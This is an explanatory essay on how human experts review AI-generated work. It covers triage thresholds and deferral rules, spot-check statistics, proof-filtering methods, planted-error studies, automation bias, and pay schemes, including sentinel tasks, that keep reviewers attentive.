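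A triage cut-off that suits one place may not suit another. Transpara's settings should have put about a tenth of the Swedish scans at score 10, but the figure was 7.2%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews the literature from 2015 to 2025 and concludes that a programme can't rely on the published average without testing the AI on its own scans.

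Some cases never get an AI score. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* reports that at NHS Grampian in Scotland, an old coding fault kept 29% of women's images from reaching the AI. The AI's exclusion rules then ruled out 10% of the examinations that did reach it. In MASAI, under 1% of scans went without a score, and two readers examined each of those. A team that has cut its staff to match the expected savings will struggle on a day when a third of its cases have no score.

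Outside medicine, the larger difficulty is the lack of a registry. If a consulting report contains a wrong figure, nobody may ever trace the damage back to it, so the team can't use that error to calibrate a risk score.

### Deferral

A risk score ranks cases by how likely the machine is to be wrong. That is the right ranking only if the expert does equally well on all of them. Suppose the machine errs on 30% of one kind of case and the expert on 28%, because these cases are hard for anyone. On another kind, the machine errs on 15% and the expert on 3%. A team that followed the risk score would give the expert the harder cases, which would reduce errors by two per hundred cases she took over, whereas giving her the easier cases would reduce them by twelve.

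Under deferral, the system hands over a case when the expert's advantage is worth her time:

(machine's chance of error − expert's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of the expert's time

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 1970 on a simpler version of the same idea, in which a program can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The full rule requires more knowledge than triage because the team must estimate the expert's error rate on each kind of case as well as the machine's.

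A retrospective mammography study suggests that accuracy could improve when AI defers some cases to radiologists. The AI closed the scans it confidently classed as normal and referred the rest to a radiologist, whom it also assisted. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that this combination caught 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the AI alone. It also cleared more of the healthy women than either did. Because the study used old scans, the results don't reflect how radiologists' behavior might change if they saw only the difficult cases.

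The two costs in the rule can also change with the expert's workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when experts have limited capacity, the cost of handing over a case depends on how busy they are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the expert's accuracy as changing with the number of cases she has already handled. Its system keeps a running count of those cases, uses it when deciding whether to pass her the next one, and keeps her total between a lower and an upper limit.

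Deferral fails when the machine is confident and wrong, because it keeps those cases instead of referring them to an expert, and the team may never find out. In the learning problem closest to the one that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies, the system receives the right answer only for cases it declines to answer. Such a system could make the same confident mistake for months while its record on the referred cases looked fine. Experts could catch such mistakes by checking a random sample of the cases it kept.

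### What a random audit can and cannot tell

A random audit works without a risk score or any estimate of the expert's ability, but it needs a properly random sample and a check thorough enough to find the errors. If 10% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who detects 70% of the wrong ones would estimate the error rate at 7%.

Audits are good at estimating the error rate of a whole stream of work. If an expert checks 40 random drafts and finds 4 wrong, she can be 95% confident that the error rate lies between about 3% and 24%. That range is wide, but it is enough to correct a colleague who believed the rate was 1%. The width depends mainly on how many drafts she checks, and hardly at all on whether the machine produced 400 or 40,000. (Showing that a rate is low enough to stop checking takes far more, such as the 352 clean drafts in Lijo's example.)

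A random check is much worse at clearing one long document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out the chance that a spot check misses every error. Let the document contain *n* claims, of which *f* are false, and let the reviewer check *b* of them at random. The chance that she sees none of the false ones is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from the true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *b* from all of them:

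C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

If a document has 20 claims and two are false, a reviewer who checks ten at random will miss both false claims 24% of the time. If the AI pads the document to 100 claims and the same two are false, she will miss both 81% of the time. The longer document is more likely to pass with both errors undetected, even though its error rate is lower.

Bańka and Chudziak then ask how much a clean result should reassure her. Suppose half of all such documents have no errors and the other half have two. Before checking, she should be 50% sure a document is clean. If the document with 20 claims passes ten checks, she can be 81% sure. If the one with 100 claims passes ten checks, she can be only 55% sure, which is little more than before she checked. To be 90% sure about the long document, she would have to check 67 of its claims.

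When there are only a few errors, the amount of checking therefore has to grow about as fast as the document. Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulated audits on sets of claims from two fact-checking collections, and the results followed the formula closely. This match was nearly guaranteed because the simulated auditor sampled at random and never made a mistake. Real errors may cluster in one table or follow from one wrong assumption, and a reviewer who knows where they tend to cluster can do better than random sampling.

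Audits are also a limited safeguard for triage when errors are rare. A team that leaves low-risk work unread should sample some of it to check that errors there stay rare. In Córdoba, radiologists would have had to read about 1,800 of the unread mammograms, on average, to find one known cancer. An audit of a few hundred would probably find no cancers even if the AI's misses had doubled.

### Filtering when good candidates are rare

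Most machine-generated proofs of open conjectures are invalid, so the expert is looking for the few that are valid, whereas in screening most cases are fine and she is looking for the few that are not. If 1% of candidate proofs are valid, an expert without a filter reads, on average, 100 for every valid one she finds.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, by Nie, Ye and colleagues, therefore caps the share of valid candidates its automated filter may lose, for example at 5%. The filter, called OSVERIFY, has two steps.

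1. **Propose errors.** A language model looks for possible errors in the whole solution. It then splits the solution into two parts, and those into two again, and searches each part with the full text still in view. The aim is to miss nothing, so many of the proposed errors are false alarms.
2. **Validate each error.** A second model call takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to sink the solution. The system repeats this 16 times for each error. If the share of "serious" verdicts on any single error reaches a threshold, it rejects the solution.

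The design assumes that judging a named error is easier for a model than finding one, which requires searching the whole solution. Nie and colleagues tested this by having one model do both jobs on research-level problems. A wrong item got a higher rejection score than a right one 68% of the time when the model judged whole solutions and 90% of the time when it judged single proposed errors (guessing would give 50%).

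Their baseline was a vote, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. This table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while losing at most 5% of the valid ones. The last column works out how many research-level candidates an expert would read for each valid one, if 1% of candidates were valid:

| Method | Invalid rejected, Putnam competition problems | Invalid rejected, research problems | Candidates read per valid one |
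|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Voting | 38% | 36% | 68 |
| OSVERIFY | 70% | 58% | 45 |
| OSVERIFY with a trained validator | 90% | 62% | 40 |

Across three benchmarks, the filter left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions on average than voting did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. These experiments used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability.

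The rates somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same solutions they scored. A team working on an open problem would have to set the threshold in advance, using valid solutions to other problems, and could not be sure that the 5% limit would still hold. When Nie and colleagues required that no valid competition solution be rejected, the untrained version with the weaker model could not reject anything.

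They then used the filter with stronger models on real research. It found mathematical mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results survived correction. They also paired the filter with a system that searches for proofs, and the two together proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, part of a far-reaching programme in number theory. Human experts confirmed the proofs. Separately, the filter found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

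These successes are good evidence that proofs that pass the filter can be worth an expert's time, but they don't show how many valid proofs the filter rejected. Someone would have to read the rejected proofs to find out, and checking a random sample would help little because so few of them are valid.

### Choosing the reviewer

Choosing the AI model that does best on its own as the reviewer, though natural, can go badly. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) tested two models that had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Bui and Mai had each model review a third model's answers, 786 of which were right, and kept whatever answer the reviewer gave.

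| Reviewer | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku repaired more errors but still made the work worse overall, because it spoiled more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. A reviewer's net effect is the number of errors repaired minus the number of right answers spoiled, and a test of solo ability measures neither. The same is true of a human reviewer who can overwrite the draft. The questions came from a set that favours disagreement, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary work.

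A team choosing between reviewers needs verified answers only for the items on which the reviewers disagree, because they score the same on the rest. In one of Bui and Mai's examples, two procedures for quoting figures on electricity demand in Singapore differed on just 5 of 48 reports, and rechecking those five showed that the procedures were equally accurate. Bui and Mai then recomputed all 48 reports and found that each procedure had got only eight right. Checking only the disagreements would not have revealed that both procedures were usually wrong.

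### Delegating only what is cheap to check

All of these methods sort outputs that already exist, but a team can also decide beforehand which tasks to give the machine. If an expert redoes every failed draft by hand, delegating a task saves time on average only if the machine's success rate is higher than the share of the manual time that she spends on instructions and checks. Suppose instructions and checks take 30% of the time she would need to do the task by hand. She then saves 30% of that time on average if the machine succeeds 60% of the time, but loses 5% if it succeeds only 25% of the time.

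So a team needs two numbers for each type of task, the success rate and the cost of checking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) supplies the success rates for its own researchers' coding agents, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports more of them. These are OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents succeeded without help:

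| Type of research task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI doesn't report how long checking takes alongside its rates. As a rough guide, graders in *GDPval* needed 27% of the time it took to do a task by hand. If checking took the same share of time here, handing over the monitoring of training runs would save about half of the time a researcher spends on it, while handing over the code that runs models would save no time. The real gap could be wider, since a mistake in such code may be harder to spot than a mistaken report on a training run. But many failed drafts need only a repair.

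A success rate of this kind also depends on what people choose to hand over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of its agents' improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers stop delegating the tasks that agents tend to fail, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. A manager who used the higher rate to predict results on those tasks would overestimate the agents.

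The rule fails outright when a check is easy only because it covers very little. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. A team that took only a quick look would pass such work and class the whole type of task as safe to delegate. The rule also stops teams from giving machines long chains of reasoning, since checking these takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, if Feng and Liu are right.

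OpenAI's researchers supervise agents during a task as well as checking the result at the end. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a Help Net Security article, describes company data from January to July 2026 in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This supervision is hard to schedule because researchers have to notice that an agent has gone off course while they are busy with something else.

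She usually supervises several agents at once. Infobae reports that two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times in October, and that the agents did 5.7 working days' worth of work per researcher per day. Even if she spent a full eight hours supervising, she would have about 84 minutes for each day's worth of the agents' work.

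## Do experts catch the errors in the drafts they review?

The reviewer in the earlier examples recognised 70% of wrong drafts, an invented figure. Researchers measure real detection rates by planting errors in drafts, giving the drafts to qualified people to review and counting how many errors they miss.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports a test in which 20 practising primary care doctors handled 18 AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either a false statement or a harmful omission. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the drafts containing errors without changing anything.

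That puts the detection rate near 33%, less than half the invented figure. At that rate, even a team that reviewed all 400 of the day's drafts would let through about 27 of the 40 wrong ones. The two results also imply that in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited a wrong draft but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of checking would count those replies as checked. The exact detection rate is uncertain because 20 doctors and four errors give only 80 chances to catch one.

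In live use, doctors have relied on such drafts much less. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts at first and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. A doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, but she may not have noticed them either. The errors can be serious. In another study the review covers, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death.

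Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but kept a meaningful part of its wording in only about a quarter of all replies. The researchers take this as a sign of safe use. But they did not count errors in the replies, so their data can't show whether the clinicians caught errors in the drafts.

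### Radiologists looking for errors

Reviewers catch many more errors when finding them is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%.

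The benchmark *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors that its designers meant to be clinically significant. Two of four board-certified radiologists read each report and marked errors without knowing how many to expect. They marked an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four planted ones, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. Even if every error they marked was a planted one, they found at most 90% of the planted errors in the first group and 84% in the second, and the true shares could be much lower.

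The radiologists also disagreed with the designers about which errors mattered. They graded 71% of the invented findings insignificant, often because the finding was benign. This complicates any study with planted errors, since a reviewer who leaves an error in place may have seen it and judged it harmless.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two trainees had to finish and sign reports rather than just look for errors. They reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts had one to three planted errors. A separate radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with AI drafts and 0.38 with templates. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with AI drafts and 573 with templates.

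The difference in errors could easily be due to chance, and the study is too small to show that wrong drafts did no harm. Still, the results suggest that the readers fixed many of the planted errors. About 15 of the 30 AI-assisted reports started with at least one planted error, and the 30 finished reports contained about eight significant errors in total. If all the planted errors were significant, the readers removed at least half. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that sells radiology AI.

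These readers may have done better than the doctors answering messages because they had to examine the scan anyway, whereas a doctor can read a plausible reply and send it without opening the patient's record. Stronger evidence is scarce. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They could not combine the error rates because too few studies measured comparable outcomes.

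### Where 63.6% and 7.8% come from

Discussions of AI-drafted notes often include a more encouraging result. In a passage of *For the record* about clinicians editing and approving drafts, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) say that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. Zhou and colleagues took 217 notes that physicians had dictated in 2016 and compared each version with a careful transcription of the recording. The percentages are shares of *notes* containing at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly change how somebody interprets the note and so affect the patient's care. Two groups of people reviewed the notes in turn:

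| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. The physicians faced a harder set of errors, because the transcriptionists had already fixed the easy ones. Still, the study is much better evidence that professional editors catch errors than that clinicians do when they glance over a draft before signing it.

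Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them in full. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass".

### Why omissions are hard to see

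One of the errors Zhou and colleagues collected got through both reviews. A physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the physician signed an order for a dose every four hours.

Omissions take longer to find than false statements. A reviewer can check a false statement by comparing it with the source, but an omission leaves nothing in the draft that looks wrong and no sentence to look up. To find one, she has to go through the source, decide what belongs in the draft and search the draft for each item. This requires her to know what a complete draft would contain.

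In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on AI reviewers of clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and recorded how often the reviewer scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, the reviewers succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

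Changing the wording of the instructions barely helped. Detection improved when the reviewer first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, as the explanation predicts. But the better of two versions of this method flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. Both versions had trouble when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a note could omit an examination finding from the section where it belonged but mention it in the conclusion, and so read quite normally.

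There is little evidence that people find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions at about the same rate as false statements. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the number of dropped words fell by 24% between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, while the number of other errors fell by 32%, a difference small enough to be chance. Doctors may have an advantage over AI reviewers in catching omissions, because they have learned from years of writing to patients what a reply should contain. Or the doctors in Biro's simulation may have been as poor at checking statements as they were at noticing gaps.

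Omissions matter because they are common as well as harder to catch. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. False statements are more often dangerous, though. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI invented 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They found that 44% of the inventions could do major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. These rates imply about six or seven dangerous inventions per 1,000 sentences of notes, and about six dangerous omissions per 1,000 sentences of transcript.

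### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The review's clearest experimental evidence comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

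*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI findings and once without. Some findings were false alarms, where the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans cleared, no AI shown | False-alarm brain scans cleared, AI shown |
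|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram results probably overstate the harm from wrong AI suggestions, because they compare them with right ones, which may have helped. The brain-scan experiment isolates the harm better because it compares a false AI finding with no AI at all. The false finding did not sway the most experienced readers, but each percentage in that experiment is based on only 30 readings. Even without AI, the readers cleared only about 60% of these scans, so some of their mistakes with AI reflect how hard the scans were.

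People do not always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed another person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

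### Haste, fluent text and low stakes

A reviewer can also miss errors because she is in a hurry, whether or not she trusts the machine. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last opening the patient's message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. The extra 19 seconds are about enough to read a 50-word draft, but not to check it against a medical record too. Zhou and colleagues also suspected that a lack of time explained the unfilled question marks they found. Neither study varied the time available, so we can't tell from them how many more errors the clinicians would have caught with an extra minute.

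Fluent writing may hide mistakes, because readers tend to take confident, well-organised prose as a sign of knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. Fluency can't be the whole explanation for missed errors, because Dratsch's radiologists saw a category and the aneurysm readers saw marks on a scan, and many of them still followed the wrong suggestion.

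Doctors might well check more carefully in a real clinic than in the simulations, where less was at stake. Biro's doctors knew that no patient would read their replies, and bonuses helped people reject wrong answers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment. But doctors in a clinic would also have more interruptions.

High stakes don't guarantee a check, however. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a court filing that contained invented citations, even though a lawyer's reputation depends on her filings. Invented citations are among the easiest errors to catch, since anybody with access to a legal database can look up the case. Either nobody looked these up or somebody ignored the result. This incident doesn't give a detection rate, because the fakes that lawyers remove before filing never become news.

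### What code reviewers say and do

Programmers say they are warier of AI than these results suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about code written by people and by AI. When asked how they check complicated logic, 52.6% said they would trust a human author's reasoning, while only 15.0% said they would trust AI output if the tests pass.

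The two options are not quite parallel, since one concerns a person's reasoning and the other a finished product and its tests. But other answers suggest the same pattern. The share who run or inspect tests rose from 52.1% for human code to 65.0% for AI code, and the share who rewrite part of the logic themselves rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. With AI code, fewer respondents reported asking for explanations and more reported trying things out, but they did not report using more kinds of check.

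All of this evidence is self-reported, and an experiment that Rahman and colleagues summarise gives reason to treat it with caution. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was harder to follow. If that result holds in ordinary work, the wariness that programmers describe may not protect them from errors in complex code, where they are most likely to miss them.

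### When the draft is right and the reviewer is wrong

Wariness can also delay correct code. Rahman and colleagues asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably not wrong but they can't verify it in time. For human code, 19.4% would block the change until somebody settled the doubt, compared with 43.9% for AI code. If the reviewers' judgments are reliable, most of the code they block this way is correct.

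False rejections were rare in the radiology benchmark. The radiologists read reports with no planted errors 32 times and logged three errors, none of which they considered significant. The few false rejections in the breast-screening study had worse consequences, because second readers dismissed some cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

Studies can count false rejections only if someone knows the right answer, and the expert's own answer may be wrong. Researchers often grade AI-written clinical notes against notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these reference notes with transcripts of the consultations and found material discrepancies in every one, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave things out. But a reviewer who treated the clinician's note as complete would mark an AI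 draft wrong for including something the patient said but the clinician left out.

The same thing happened in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, typically a day's work or less for a world expert. The model's final answer was right on 49. The graders had first marked several of those answers wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the mistakes.

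As machines improve, the expert is at fault in a larger share of disagreements. If experts make a mistake in 4% of their solutions and the machine is wrong 20% of the time, the expert is at fault in about one disagreement in six. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the expert is at fault in about two out of three. A reviewer who finds that a draft contradicts her own answer should therefore recheck both, which takes longer than rejecting the draft.

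## What keeps experts attentive and skilled when the machine is nearly always right?

A reviewer who checks 40 drafts a day from a machine that gets one in a thousand wrong will see an error about once every five weeks. On most days, the finished work looks the same whether or not she checked it. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the machine gets more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An employer may then do best to accept occasional failures, delay adopting the better machine, or even choose a worse one because it keeps people alert.

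### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the machine gets a share p of drafts wrong. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which her employer can't observe. More effort makes her more likely to catch an error. If she misses one, the machine's wrong answer goes out.

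In the simplest case, her detection rate equals her effort, the effort costs her e²/2, and she earns a reward R for every correct output. Her expected gain per draft is

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected reward at a rate of R × p and her cost at a rate of e, so she stops at e = R × p. To keep her effort at 0.5, where she catches half the errors, the employer has to offer 0.5/p:

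| Machine's error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay with no checking | Expected pay at effort 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 |

In every row, checking adds 0.25 to her pay and takes effort equivalent to 0.125. Nearly all the rest of her pay is for answers the machine got right without her.

Yin and colleagues prove that any reviewer pay that rises linearly with accuracy, including pay based on random spot checks, must grow at least as fast as 1/p as the machine's error rate, p, falls. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target, might do better, but if they depend only on accuracy, pay must still grow without limit. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it must grow at least as fast as log(1/p).

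The proof extends the example's reasoning. Effort can change accuracy only by a fraction of p, so when accuracy is close to 1 − p, pay must rise by at least C/p per unit of accuracy, where C depends on how much effort the employer wants. If a single pay rule has to be that steep at every error rate, adding up the slopes gives a total rise in pay of at least C log(1/p).

An employer who knows the error rate can avoid most of the expense by pooling drafts, because the pay rule no longer has to work at every rate. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the employer offers a single bonus of 824 for a batch of 1,000 drafts that goes out with no errors. The reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5. She wins the bonus about 61% of the time, so her expected pay is 0.50 per draft instead of 499.75. A fine of 500 for each escaped error would give her the same incentive and cost her 0.25 per draft on average,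 but Yin and colleagues rule out fines by assuming that pay can't fall below zero.

The problem is therefore less hopeless than the theorem makes it look, though neither scheme is attractive. A reviewer who did exactly what her employer wanted would still lose the batch bonus four times in ten, and she might not be able to pay the fine. Someone would also have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and the employer would not need a reviewer if that were easy.

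Wharton also recommends machines with predictable weak spots. Suppose the overall error rate is 1%, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the drafts, which the reviewer can recognise in advance. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 on those drafts keeps her effort there at 0.5. The other drafts contain no errors, so she needs no reward for checking them.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which separates the expert's pay from the machine's accuracy. The employer mixes in *sentinel tasks*, which are drafts with a planted error, and pays her a bonus for each planted error she catches. She can't tell which drafts are sentinels, so she has to spread her effort over all the drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts are sentinels and the bonus is 10. Extra effort raises her expected bonus at a rate of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she chooses an effort of 0.5 whatever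 the machine's error rate. The bonuses cost 0.25 per draft on average, and the employer needs to know the right answers only for the sentinels.

All of this depends on the planted errors looking natural. An employer can insert errors into correct drafts, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the machine would never make. It can also reuse old drafts in which people found real errors, if it has enough of them. Yin and colleagues argue that a planted error that isn't fully realistic can still work when errors are much harder to find than to fix, as in proofreading, because the reviewer has to read closely to find it.

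If she can spot some of the sentinels, she thinks the other drafts are less likely to be sentinels, and her effort on them falls in proportion. In the example, when her estimate of that likelihood is a fifth too low, her effort drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can spot every sentinel at a glance, she has no reason to check anything else.

Sentinels also take review time away from real work. Of a day's 400 drafts, 20 would be sentinels. At an error rate of 0.1%, planted errors would outnumber real ones by about 50 to 1.

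The employer must also make sure that no planted error reaches a patient or a customer. At an effort of 0.5, the reviewer misses about 10 of the 20 planted errors a day and lets through about 0.2 real ones. If the system for withdrawing missed planted errors failed 2% of the time, about 0.2 of them would also escape each day, doubling the total.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers who respond to money as the model assumes, so their results can't show how people would behave.

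### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport security has used planted errors for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted threats exist only on the screen, so a missed one can't get through security. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the planted threat. At many airports, under an EU regulation, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

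When real threats are very rare, screeners become less inclined to raise an alarm, and they miss a larger share of the threats. The system also addresses this problem, because planted threats make alarms a normal part of the job.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. They did far better than the doctors who missed two thirds of the planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, although looking for a gun is a very different task. The study had no comparison group without planted threats, so it can't show how much planting them helped. The 88% also may not apply to real bombs, which people take trouble to hide.

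To find out how realistic the planted threats looked, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. The screeners knew that every image contained a planted threat, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would at work.

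If reviewers of AI drafts could recognise a third of the sentinels on sight, only 3.4% of the drafts that looked ordinary would be sentinels, instead of 5%. In Yin and colleagues' example, effort would fall to about 0.34, and the employer would have to raise the bonus from 10 to about 15 to restore it. The scheme can therefore still work when a moderate number of sentinels are recognisable, but it costs the employer more.

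### An experiment with bonuses

Employers can also reward people for thinking for themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Thinking Pays Off* that a rational person may follow an AI that is less accurate than she is, because following it takes no effort. If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing and working out her own answer feels like losing 1p, she should accept the AI's answer even when it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than hers.

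They asked 180 people to identify objects in 30 distorted images. For each image, a participant could accept the AI's answer or solve it alone, and she could see how confident the AI was. Holstein and colleagues compared three ways of paying them, each worth at most £1.80:

| Scheme | Any correct answer | Bonus for solving it alone correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | none |
| Static bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
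| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |

The dynamic bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the combined performance of person and machine. The static bonus led people to chase the bonus at the expense of good answers, probably because it could pay them more to ignore better advice. On an image where the AI is right 95% of the time and the participant 60%, accepting the AI's answer earns 2.9p on average and solving it alone earns 3.6p.

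Working alone also took time. Participants had five minutes for 30 images, or ten seconds each, so a person who puzzled over one image had less time for the rest. An employer who tries a scheme like this should measure how much work people finish as well as how accurate it is.

The experiment shows that the target of a bonus matters, but it is weaker evidence about machines that are nearly always right. Holstein and colleagues chose ten of the images because people did better than the AI on them. The task also required no expertise. Participants either accepted the AI's answer or replaced it, whereas a reviewer has to find the fault in a draft.

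### How much practice does skill need?

Paying a reviewer to check the work won't help if she can no longer recognise an error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "the act of being an overseer degrades the capacities oversight requires", because people who supervise a machine stop doing the work that built their skills.

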